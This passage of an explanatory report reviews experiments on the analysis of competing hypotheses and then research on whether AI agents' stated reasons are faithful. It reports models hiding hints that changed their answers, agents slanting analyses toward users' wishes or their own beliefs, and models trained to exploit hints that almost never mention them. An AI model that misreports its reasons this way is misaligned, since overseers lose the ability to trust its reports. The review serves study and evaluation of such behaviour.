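The web shop's manager can learn something from a list of alternatives even if writing it did not help the agent. Many people who recommend such lists also think that working through rival explanations makes anyone more likely to settle on the right one. Heuer believed this about the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), and most of the relevant experiments test his method on people. The results are discouraging for ACH's matrix, but much less informative about the simpler habit of naming alternatives and giving reasons against them, because both groups in most of the experiments did this in some form.

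### The explosion on the USS Iowa

In the only earlier experiment on ACH, Folker found in 1999 that the method helped intelligence analysts solve one problem but not another. Cheikes and colleagues wanted a test with far more evidence. They gave 24 employees of a research company three explanations for a 1989 explosion in a gun turret of the battleship USS Iowa. A crewman might have rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity might have ignited the powder, or the gun captain might have planted a device.

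The participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four batches of 15. After each batch, they divided 100 points among the explanations according to how likely each seemed. Half took a short ACH tutorial and rated every item in a matrix as they read it. The others read without the matrix and filled it in at the end so that the researchers could compare the ratings.

The first two batches of evidence favoured the ramming and the planted device, while the later ones contained more evidence against both. By the researchers' own reckoning, static electricity should have finished first, but both groups still put the ramming first. After the last batch, people who had used the matrix gave static electricity 32 points on average, and the others gave it 29.

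The researchers measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who favoured an explanation then rated the next batch of evidence as stronger support for it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among participants who had never worked as intelligence analysts, though, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among those who had, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, so the method gave them no detectable benefit. Each subgroup had only five to seven people.

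The matrix changed how people misread evidence. Both groups sometimes saw meaning in items that the researchers considered neutral. People without the matrix took 61 of 78 such items as support for an explanation, while those with it took 53 of 101, close to an even split. This is a modest point in favour of ACH, but nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment couldn't show whether the matrix brought anyone closer to the truth.

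### Fifty analysts and four tribes

In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 British intelligence analysts, who averaged 14 months in the job, a problem with a calculable answer. A captured man belongs to one of four fictional tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of those traits the man had. A random half of the analysts had ACH training and used the method, while the rest had no training and could work as they liked.

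If the traits are independent, the correct probabilities come from the same multiplication as in the web-shop example. The third column below uses only the traits, and the fourth also uses each tribe's size.

| Tribe | Share of population | Probability from the traits alone | Probability from traits and population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | 33% | 46% |
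| Dengo | 45% | 15% | 31% |

An analyst who went by the traits alone would put Acanda first, although it is the least likely of the four. ACH has no step for considering the population shares. *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports that, in the same 50 analysts' worksheets, only three of the 25 who used ACH had considered the shares, compared with 13 of the 25 who had not learned the method.

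The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points, and the other group's by 21. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The gap between the groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't favour ACH. Nine of 25 analysts in the ACH group named the right tribe, as did eight of 24 in the other group. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without.

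ACH clearly helped the analysts judge how useful each trait was for telling the tribes apart. The ACH group's ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with a mathematical measure of usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. Filling in the matrix seems to have taught them which traits mattered, but it didn't teach them how to draw a conclusion from those traits. Within the ACH group, people who rated the traits well were hardly more accurate than people who rated them badly.

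This may be because the trial compared people who followed ACH loosely with people who had, in many cases, reinvented part of it. Heuer's method ranks hypotheses by the evidence against them, but the worksheets show that only five of the 25 trained analysts did that, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides. Only one used the scoring scale consistently across the evidence, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Of the untrained analysts, 14 drew a matrix with hypotheses across the top unprompted.

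### Less tidy evidence

In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, Karvetski and Mandel (2020) used vaguer evidence, which is closer to ordinary intelligence work than exact percentages and a truthful prisoner. They asked 227 Canadian graduates to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each file contained statements from two informants of varying reliability and a background check in which one answer was described as "likely" or "highly likely".

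These cases had no right answers, so the researchers tested whether people's judgments were consistent. The six files formed three pairs, with the same evidence pointing the opposite way in the second file of each pair. Someone who gave a 70% chance of a gang member in one file should therefore give a 70% chance of a street artist in the other file in the pair. People who used ACH were off by 22 percentage points on average, and people who used no method were off by 18, a small difference of borderline statistical significance. ACH made no significant difference on the other measures, such as whether the two probabilities added up to 100%.

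The matrix also encouraged people to count uninformative evidence. Some participants had said beforehand that a certain type of informant was right only half the time, so a statement from such an informant should not have changed how likely they thought either explanation was. In the matrix, evidence of this quality still moved the scores about a third as far as evidence that people considered certain.

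An earlier experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin found a similar problem with duplicate evidence. People using ACH tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. Participants also made judgments before and after using ACH, and their averaged judgments were more accurate before they used it.

Whitesmith (2019) tested ACH on an intelligence scenario and found that it reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Confirmation bias also affected the scores people entered in the matrix, which is a serious problem for a method mainly meant to counter that bias. For example, someone who already blames the update can mark the customers' silence as "neutral", and the matrix will still look rigorous.

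Part of the trouble may come from the table's layout. In an experiment with 161 staff and students at a British university, people who saw the hypotheses in rows were less likely to rely only on supporting evidence than people who saw them in columns, the layout Heuer recommends. The researchers think it is easier to weigh one hypothesis at a time by reading across a row. An agent can easily swap the rows and columns, so this is worth trying.

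### Experiments in legal cases

*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, 2021) tested ACH with 191 law students, who were given a criminal case with a main suspect. The students could ask six questions from a list of 24, half of which would bring out incriminating information and half exonerating. Some had learned about ACH and the rest about biases in general. Both groups preferred the exonerating questions, so there was no bias towards guilt for ACH to correct. The students also failed to apply the method properly, and only about a third of those who learned it reported using the matrix.

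*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) did find a bias. The participants were 159 psychologists and psychology students who knew how German expert witnesses assess whether a statement is credible. They all read the same ambiguous file on an alleged case of child abuse, but some believed the defence had hired them, some the alleged victim's lawyer and some the court. The researchers scored the evidence each person called most important from −1 (all of it favoured the defence) to +1 (all of it favoured the other side).

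Most of the evidence that people chose favoured the defence, which is unsurprising because German experts must rule out other explanations before they call a statement credible. But their choices also depended on which side had supposedly hired them. Without ACH, the average score was −0.80 for those working for the defence and −0.66 for those working for the alleged victim. With ACH, the scores were −0.94 and −0.71, a wider gap, though this could be chance. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by the same researchers in which ACH improved neither the search for evidence nor the recognition of diagnostic evidence.

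### What the comparison groups did

The comparison groups in these experiments also considered alternatives, so the results are weaker evidence against asking an AI agent to do so than they seem. Mandel and colleagues told their untrained analysts to consider how likely each hypothesis was and "also say why alternative hypotheses were rejected", which is almost word for word what a manager might ask of an agent.

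| Experiment | Participants | What the comparison group did | Effect of adding ACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheikes and colleagues | 24 employees of a research company | Divided points among three given explanations | Less bias, but only in people with no analysis experience |
| Mandel and colleagues | 50 intelligence analysts | Considered four given hypotheses and explained why they rejected the others | Better at spotting useful clues, no more accurate |
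| Karvetski and Mandel | 227 graduates | Gave a probability for each of two given explanations | No more coherent, slightly less consistent |
| Maegherman and colleagues | 191 law students | Learned about biases in general | No bias in either group to reduce |
| Otzipka and Volbert | 159 psychologists and students | Followed a legal standard that requires alternative hypotheses | No significant effect |

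These experiments therefore show that a matrix adds little for people who already have the rival explanations in front of them. None of the five included a group that considered only one explanation, so they can't show how much worse people would have done that way. Such a group would have resembled an agent that gives a single diagnosis with no alternatives.

Thinking of hypotheses may be the most valuable step, but participants also rarely had to do it, because the researchers supplied the hypotheses in nearly every case. In the web-shop example, the leading explanation changed only once the list included faulty records. A method that didn't improve the scoring could still be worth using if it made people think of the missing explanation more often.

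### Simpler instructions

Some experiments have tested simple instructions instead of a whole procedure. The best-known instruction is "consider the opposite", from Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984). According to Dhami and colleagues, imagining how they would have responded if a piece of evidence had pointed the other way made people less inclined to dismiss evidence that conflicted with their views.

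The instruction suits an agent because it applies to one piece of evidence at a time. Suppose the web shop's agent argues that steady visitor numbers rule out a seasonal dip. It should ask what it would have concluded if visitor numbers had fallen. If it would still have blamed the update, reasoning that word of a broken checkout had spread, then the visitor numbers did not test its diagnosis.

The wording of a question can help too. Williams and Mandel found in 2007 that people judged probabilities more accurately and coherently when the question mentioned both that something would happen and that it would not. A manager could ask how likely it is that the update caused the fall rather than that something else did. This takes no extra effort, and it at least reminds the agent that there are other possible causes.

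However, other instructions of this sort have failed. Otzipka and Volbert describe experiments by Sauerland and colleagues, who also led mock expert witnesses to favour the side that had hired them. Telling these mock experts to consider information both for and against the reliability of a witness's statement did not remove the bias, and neither did giving them three alternative scenarios. Those participants saw the scenarios after reading the case file, when they might already have made up their minds, so Arbiyah and colleagues presented an alternative scenario beforehand. Their two experiments are the closest thing in the literature to a direct test of giving someone an alternative. Neither found an effect, and the combined data showed only a very small one.

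Asking for too many alternatives can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list many ways an event could have turned out differently saw the actual outcome as more inevitable. They struggled to think of examples and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome had been likely. Someone checking a diagnosis should therefore probably try to think of two serious rivals rather than ten. It isn't clear that this applies to a language model, which can write ten alternatives about as easily as two, but with a greater risk that most of them are padding.

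### Whether the experiments were fair to ACH

A defender of ACH can object that the participants had too little training for these studies to be a fair test of the method. The British analysts had half a day of training, and the graduates in the graffiti experiment had one slide and some on-screen instructions.

But short training can be enough for other methods. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases made people's forecasts 6 to 11% more accurate over four years of forecasting tournaments. More practice with ACH may not help much, since a pilot study that Otzipka and Volbert cite found no benefit from adding a practice case with feedback. People who have used ACH for years may still do better. The former analysts in the USS Iowa experiment had years of experience in analysis, but not necessarily in ACH.

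A related complaint is that hardly anyone in these experiments used ACH as Heuer designed it, and the worksheets from the tribe experiment confirm this. But those analysts had just finished the training and had the eight steps printed in front of them. Dhami and colleagues add that army intelligence officers in an earlier study resisted using ACH even after repeated instructions, and that a British defence handbook tells analysts to add up supporting evidence, which contradicts the method. If trained analysts and their own organisations keep departing from the procedure, the benefits of following it properly are of limited interest to a human team, though they matter more for software, which can follow all eight steps every time.

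Defenders also call the tasks artificial. Dhami and colleagues reply that the tribe problem should have been easy to solve with ACH, since it supplied every hypothesis and exact probabilities, and that they see no reason to expect ACH to do better when the evidence is unclear. That reply is reasonable for the scoring of evidence but less convincing for the rest of the method. A real analyst may spend a week on a case, forget much of the early evidence, and never think of the right explanation. A written matrix might help with the forgetting, and a group session on hypotheses might help analysts think of more explanations, but a one-page puzzle can hardly test either benefit.

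The best defense of ACH is that it was always meant to do more than improve accuracy. In the tribe experiment, 15 of the 25 ACH users checked how far their conclusion depended on their assumptions, compared with only one of the untrained analysts. All 12 pieces of evidence were written down by 23 of the ACH users and 17 of the others. A reviewer would want both, but one who trusted the matrices would have been misled in the nine cases where the analyst's conclusion did not follow from them.

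### Analytic techniques as skills for AI

*Before the Action*, the 2026 benchmark, tested a set of analytic skills on 15 language models. The researchers took 988 reports on subjects such as accidents, computer failures and scientific findings, and rewrote them without their conclusions. Each model then proposed hypotheses worth investigating. In one condition, it answered in a single pass. In the other, it could first choose from 12 techniques, including ACH and structured brainstorming, and apply several in sequence.

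Another AI model compared anonymized answers in pairs, and the results were used to give each model a rating, much as in chess. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs ranked the models almost identically. With the techniques, nine of the 15 models gained rating points and six lost them, and the average change was very close to zero. Kimi K2.5 rose from winning 12% of its comparisons to 21%, while Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 72% to 57%.

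The published ratings behind that average differ by subject. On financial analysis, computer failures and safety investigations, 11 of the 15 models did better with the techniques, with an average gain of about 25 points. On the three scientific subjects, 12 of the 15 did worse, with an average loss of about 25 points. The scientific tasks required a single hypothesis, while the others allowed any number. Techniques for generating and comparing alternatives may well produce a better set of hypotheses without making it easier to pick the best one. If so, they are better suited to an agent that has to explain why a server crashed and show the rival explanations than to one that only has to give its preferred explanation.

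In several cases, a model using the techniques worked out a rich set of possibilities in its intermediate writing, then dropped most of them from its final answer. Someone reading only that answer would never have seen them. This is a good reason to ask the agent to include the alternatives in the deliverable, not only to consider them.

The benchmark's judge assessed whether hypotheses were well grounded, distinct and useful, but not whether they included the true cause. An agent could therefore score well with four plausible explanations that were all wrong. The ratings also combine all 12 techniques, so ACH may have done better or worse than the rest. The models tested were current in early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

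### Alternatives or just more thinking

A model that applies several techniques in sequence also reasons at greater length than one that answers in one pass, and language models often answer better when they reason longer, whatever the reasoning is about. Where the techniques helped, some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning can't fully explain the cases where the techniques hurt, but those cases do show that it didn't guarantee a better answer.

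Separating the effect of comparing explanations from the effect of thinking longer takes a third condition. Suppose the web shop's developers have records of 100 past faults whose causes they found. They could give the same agent each fault in three ways: with no special instructions, with an instruction to think for longer, and with an instruction to compare rival explanations while writing about as much as in the second version. Suppose the agent finds the right cause 60 times with no special instructions, 68 times when it thinks for longer and 70 times when it compares rivals. Without the second version, the developers would attribute all ten extra correct diagnoses to comparing rivals. But eight of those came from thinking longer, and the remaining difference of two in 100 could easily be luck.

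A manager needs to ask the agent to compare alternatives before it answers if the comparison itself improves the judgment. If the improvement comes from working longer, it is simpler to give the agent more time and ask for a short list of alternatives afterwards, for the reader's sake.

### From analysts to agents

Some of the reasons ACH disappointed when people used it shouldn't apply to software. Boredom won't stop an agent from completing a matrix, and a short script can add up the columns and reject a conclusion that contradicts the totals. Software can easily apply a scoring rule consistently, which could improve the judgment. In the tribe experiment, four of the five analysts who applied their scoring rule consistently picked the right tribe, compared with nine of the 29 who didn't. Those numbers are small, though, and the consistent analysts may simply have been better at the task.

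Other problems would get worse. Heuer's steps don't require an agent to consider how likely each explanation was before the evidence came in, and an agent that follows them to the letter will always count duplicate evidence twice. Human analysts sometimes avoided these mistakes by ignoring the instructions. A manager who wants an agent to use ACH should therefore also ask it to estimate those initial likelihoods and to note which pieces of evidence come from the same source.

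It is also hard to predict which agents would benefit. Karvetski and Mandel suggest that ACH might help the worst analysts and hold back the best, by drawing their attention from the problem to the procedure. The USS Iowa experiment fits that idea, since only the inexperienced gained, but the language model results do not. The lowest-rated model gained most and one of the top three lost most, but across all 15 there was almost no relationship between a model's rating without the techniques and the change they made. A company considering such a procedure for its agents would have to test it on the model it uses, and again whenever it changes models.

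Correcting people's probabilities afterwards improved their accuracy far more than ACH did. Suppose an agent gives a 60% chance that the checkout is broken, a 50% chance that the records are faulty and a 20% chance that the dip is seasonal. If only one of these can be true, the probabilities can't total more than 100%, but they total 130%. Taking ten points off each gives 50%, 40% and 10%, which add up to 100% and stay as close as possible to the original figures. When Mandel and colleagues applied this correction to their analysts' probabilities, the average error fell by 35%. When they also averaged the probabilities across all 50 analysts, it fell by 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people.

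A manager could copy this by running the agent three times, correcting each set of probabilities and taking the average. It would probably help less than it did with the analysts, because averaging removes only the mistakes that differ between runs. If all three runs of the web shop's agent leave out the card-payment company, the average will leave it out too.

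## Do an AI agent's stated reasons match what drove its choice?

The web shop's manager can call the developers to confirm that a patch would take three to five days, but the developers can't say whether the agent rejected the patch because of the delay. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the choice. If the agent would also have rejected a patch that took ten minutes, its explanation is accurate about the delay but not faithful.

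*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. An explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive and still leave out what influenced the output. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which can give conflicting results for the same model. The timing of an explanation doesn't show whether it is faithful either, because an agent can describe its real reasons after choosing or write pages of reasoning beforehand that omit what swayed it.

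### How the cue test works

In the standard test, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the answer switches to B and nothing else has changed, the remark presumably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the professor.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding one word changes a model's answer. The model reads that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the sentence says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer would mention the secrecy.

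Suppose researchers try this on 100 questions. The cue changes 40 answers, and 10 of the 40 explanations mention it, so the disclosure rate is 10 / 40, or 25%. The calculation excludes the other 60 questions because the cue had no effect on those answers, so there was nothing to disclose.

The 60 explanations where the cue did not change the answer also matter, because a model that mentioned every cue every time would have a disclosure rate of 100%. Cheah and colleagues therefore use the correlation between whether a cue changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If 15 of the 60 mention the cue, the share is 25% in both groups and the correlation is zero, so a mention tells the reader nothing about whether the cue mattered. If none of the 60 mention it, the correlation is about 0.41, although the disclosure rate is still 25%.

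### Disclosure rates since 2023

Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early results in 2023. They biased their prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by putting the correct answer to every sample question in the same position. The bias influenced the models' answers, but their explanations didn't mention it. The models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompts asked for it.

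Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so a manager can't rely on length as a sign that the reasoning is complete.

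*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer (35.5%), followed by hints that cited someone's opinion (53.9%). Training method predicted a model's disclosure rate better than model size did. These percentages are rough because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. When Young classified the same cases using three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

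The tests mostly use misleading hints, which may make models seem more open about their influences than they are. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An agent at work presumably encounters many more helpful influences than deliberately misleading ones.

All these rates describe the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but someone who receives a deliverable usually reads only the answer text. Young's companion paper *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both the reasoning and the answer text for words related to the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

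| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

The models differed widely in how often they used such words in their reasoning but not in their answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did this in 93% of its cases, and none of its 819 answers contained the words. Qwen3.5-27B did it in 19.6% of cases.

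Keyword search is a crude measure because a model can write "consistent" or "source", two of the keywords, without referring to a hint. It can also mention a professor without admitting that the professor's opinion changed its answer. Some of the 10,506 answers might have been wrong in the same way without any hint. Even so, the gap between the reasoning and the answer is too large for these flaws to explain easily. A manager who suspects an agent's stated reason is more likely to find the real one in the trace than in the report.

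### Cues that reach an agent through its tools

An agent gets much of its information from files, emails and web pages rather than from the user's message. Suppose the web shop's agent searches the manager's mailbox for complaints and finds an old email saying that gift cards are more trouble than they are worth. It then recommends undoing the update and cites the three-to-five-day delay. The email may have been the deciding factor, even though it doesn't appear in the list.

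Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of influence on 15 open-weight models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerned a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers revealed the user's political leaning in either the user's message or a tool's output, as either a plain summary or raw material such as an email chain. They then checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to fit the answer to the user's preference.

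Among answers that matched the preference, every model recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool, even though the cue's wording was identical. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Both conditions apply to an agent that reads someone's mailbox, since it gets the messages through a tool and has to infer preferences from them.

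Only about half of the answers that took a stance matched the user's preference, so some may have matched by coincidence. For those answers, an explanation that left out the cue would be accurate. This makes the absolute disclosure rates uncertain, but coincidence doesn't readily explain why disclosure was less common when the same words came from a tool.

Instructions were of limited help. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven of the 15 models, but for Qwen 3.5 this was mostly because undisclosed influence from the user's message became more common. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points.

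### Beliefs and wishes behind an analysis

An agent can be influenced by something it doesn't disclose even when nobody has planted a cue. In the vaccine and alcohol experiment described earlier, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* first measured what four agents believed. All four thought alcohol was more likely than a COVID-19 vaccine to cause throat cancer.

In one version of the invented medical records they then analysed, the exposure raised the risk of cancer. An analyst could find this by adjusting for what was known about the patients before the exposure. Also adjusting for things recorded afterwards, such as later doctor visits, hid part of the harm. Claude Opus 4.8 preferred an analysis that included those later measurements in 6% of its runs when the exposure was alcohol and in 66% when it was a vaccine. GPT-5.6 Sol never preferred such an analysis for either exposure.

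An agent might have had a medical reason to treat vaccines differently, so a second version of the experiment used records in which the exposure was harmless and the same adjustment made it look harmful. In the first version, GLM-5.2 had preferred the adjustment more often for vaccines than for alcohol, but in the second it preferred it in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. If GLM-5.2 had a settled view about which measurements belong in a vaccine study, its preference would not have reversed like this. Claude Opus 4.8 never preferred the adjustment in the second version, so the evidence for a reversal in its final choice is weaker.

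In a list of rejected alternatives after one of the bad vaccine runs, the agent could report that it rejected the simpler analysis because people who visit the doctor often are more likely to get a diagnosis. That sounds sensible, and a reader could not tell from the list that the agent sets the same consideration aside when the exposure is alcohol. The experiment did not score how often the agents' reports disclosed their beliefs, but it suggests checking for such influence by rerunning the analysis with the names disguised. If the agent blames "Update A" less readily than "the new checkout", something other than the order records has influenced it.

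An analyst can reasonably use prior beliefs. One who knows that alcohol causes cancer, for example, should need less persuading. But a manager who reads the result as a summary of the data alone will count that knowledge twice if they share it, and otherwise won't notice that it influenced the result.

A user's wishes can have a similar effect. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) had 14 models analyse invented hospital data in which a merger had raised prices by a known amount. A neutral prompt asked the model to determine the merger's effect. Other prompts began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or asked the model to show that they didn't. Across 2,160 analyses, the models that were most accurate with the neutral prompt were often those that moved furthest towards the result the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported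 much smaller price rises when the user wanted to show there were none.

These models arguably did as the user asked, and the user knows what they typed. But a colleague who receives the finished analysis doesn't, and would assume the models chose the reported method on statistical grounds. Allen and Peterson didn't measure whether the models' reports mentioned the user's wish.

Agents can also fail to act on their own judgments. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned text from unrelated questions. Where their judgments were recorded, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching to give an answer on at most 7% of questions. Otherwise, they mostly kept going until they ran out of steps. Claude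 Haiku 4.5 stopped to answer on only one of 284 questions. When the software made it answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

A stopping rule in the prompt worked only partly, and three of the smaller agents did not act on a running count of their useless results when shown one. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped partly because of the evidence, without help, and the weakest results came from small open models, so stronger agents may have less of this problem. But if an agent reports that it gave up on a supplier directory because the results were useless, it may well have judged them useless and still left only when its steps ran out. The trace shows how many more times it searched the directory after it first called the results useless.

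### Removing the objection to a rejected option

A list of rejected alternatives is easier to test than most explanations, because each entry implies a prediction. If the agent rejected the patch because of the delay, it should be more likely to choose a patch that takes an hour. The manager can change the delay to an hour, rerun the task in a fresh session, and see whether the agent now chooses the patch.

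In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran this test on small open models. Each model read a question and short profiles of four or six candidates, chose one, then named another it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Rastogi added the missing fact to that profile and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B said it had ruled out a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added that the director had died in 2010, but kept its original answer when Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about a Chilean football season.

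In one of the clearer cases, with three models and four candidates, Rastogi compared the effect of giving the model the missing fact with that of giving it an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, on roughly 380 questions. The model switched to the rejected candidate only when given the missing fact on 25 questions, and only when given the irrelevant sentence on seven. The net difference of 18 questions, or about 5%, is statistically significant but small. With three other models the figures were 10 and 6, a difference that could be due to chance. With the original models and six candidates they were 32 and 15, a difference that was not significant once Rastogi allowed for the number of comparisons.

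The strongest result came from an irrelevant sentence, in tests with six candidates. On 36 questions, the sentence drew the model to the candidate it had named as rejected but not to one it had never mentioned. On nine, the opposite happened. The rejected candidate is often the runner-up, and when two candidates are close, almost any change may tip the choice. Testing an agent this way therefore requires a control, such as a rerun that changes which developer would write the patch but keeps the delay the same.

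### When the rejected option still loses

If the agent rejects the one-hour patch too, the manager may conclude that the delay was a pretext. That doesn't follow if the agent had several reasons and each was enough. Suppose it also thought that the patch might not work, and listed both objections. In this invented example, the manager runs each version of the task 20 times:

| Change to the facts | Runs that choose the patch |
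|---|---|
| None | 2 of 20 |
| The patch takes an hour | 3 of 20 |
| The patch is certain to work | 2 of 20 |
| Both of these | 17 of 20 |
| A different developer writes the patch | 2 of 20 |

Removing either objection alone makes almost no difference, because the other is enough to rule out the patch. Removing both makes the patch the usual choice, so the two objections together explain the rejection. If the fourth row had also shown two runs, the listed objections would not have been enough to explain it. In that case, the agent might have been following something it left out, such as a standing instruction to undo any update that comes just before a problem.

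Runs also vary by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. Suppose shortening the delay raises the probability of choosing the patch from 10% to 60%. The agent would still have a 40% chance of rejecting the patch in a single rerun, even though the delay clearly matters. Ten runs of each version would make the difference fairly easy to see, because the agent would choose the patch about once with the original delay and about six times with the shorter one. That is practical for a task that takes the agent five minutes. For one that takes all day, the manager could save the evidence the agent gathered and rerun only the decision.

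A positive result shows that the agent responds to the consideration it cited, but not that this consideration drove its original choice. Telling the agent that a patch would take an hour gives it a good reason to choose the patch now, whatever made it reject the patch before. Rastogi therefore concludes that the cause of the models' original decisions is still unknown. Still, a manager deciding how to brief the agent next time mostly needs to know whether it responds to the consideration it cited.

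### The missing audit

Nobody seems to have published an audit of this kind on the lists of rejected options that agents write in their deliverables. The nearest work examines other parts of agents' reports. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), experts checked how reports handled invalid evidence, without knowing which agent wrote each one. They reviewed 32 cases in which the agent reached a point where it should not have relied on that evidence and took the wrong route. In 17, the report drew a forbidden conclusion or recommended an action that the evidence had ruled out. In the other 15, it withheld the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute. The experts judged whether the reports were valid, but a valid report can still misstate why the agent chose as it did.

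The case against agents' lists is therefore an inference. Models often fail to mention cues that changed their answers to short questions. Agents reach conclusions that depend on beliefs and wishes, and they often don't act on judgments they have made. Their lists of rejected options probably also misrepresent what drove their choices, but no one knows how often. The 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is not an estimate of how many entries in a current agent's list are honest.

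Agents could disclose their actual reasons more often than the cue tests suggest, because those tests plant influences that a model may have reason to leave out, such as a leaked answer. Most reasons for rejecting a supplier are not embarrassing. But asking for a list of reasons doesn't make the listed reasons more accurate. In a pilot by Rastogi, models said a rejected candidate lacked something on 20.8% of questions without being asked, and on 72.5% when the prompt asked for it. In both conditions, about 32% of the specific objections were false, because the supposedly missing information was in the profile.

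### Checking reasons on their merits

That last figure also supports a reply to the sceptics, because anyone who compared the objections with the profiles could have caught those mistakes without knowing what had caused the choice. Parnas and Clements made much the same point about tidied-up design documents. If the agent reports that a patch takes three to five days and the developers say two hours, the manager should reconsider the patch, whether or not the delay influenced the agent's choice.

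This check works for the reasons the agent gives, but it doesn't detect reasons the agent leaves out. An agent that favours undoing the update could give five true objections to the patch and omit the gift-card sales that count in the patch's favour, and every objection would pass. The manager can partly guard against this by asking for the best argument for each rejected option as well as the argument against it.

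Self-explanations also carry some information about how a model decides. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. The explanations raised prediction accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best-performing models they corrected roughly a third of the wrong predictions. Explanations do not make a model fully predictable, but they would not have helped if they were unrelated to how it decides. Even a modest improvement in predicting an agent is useful to someone who delegates similar tasks to it every week.

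### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Developers might also train models to give more faithful accounts. Cheah and colleagues did this with two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted words into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the answer. During training, the model earned a reward if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed the answer, or left out one that had not. The correlation between an insertion's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

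The researchers had first trained the models to predict which insertions would change their answers. The models learned to predict this well but still had trouble mentioning those insertions in their explanations. Detecting an influence and disclosing it seem to be separate skills, and the models learned both when rewarded for disclosure.

The improvement did not transfer well to other kinds of influence. Training on random words made Llama3.1-8B somewhat better at disclosing the effect of a user's stated opinion, but it did not help Qwen3-8B do so. Training on opinions did not help either model disclose the effect of random words. An agent's belief about vaccines is even less like an inserted word, and developers can't easily reward a model for disclosing an influence that they don't know how to add or remove. Other training may also make models disclose less. When Chen and colleagues at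 Anthropic trained models with rewards that encouraged them to exploit hints, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Researchers can also look inside the model instead of asking it for its reasons. As a language model works, it represents its state as long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that turns activations into text. One model describes the activations in words, and a second tries to reconstruct them from the description. Training rewards both models when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to preserve information about the activations.

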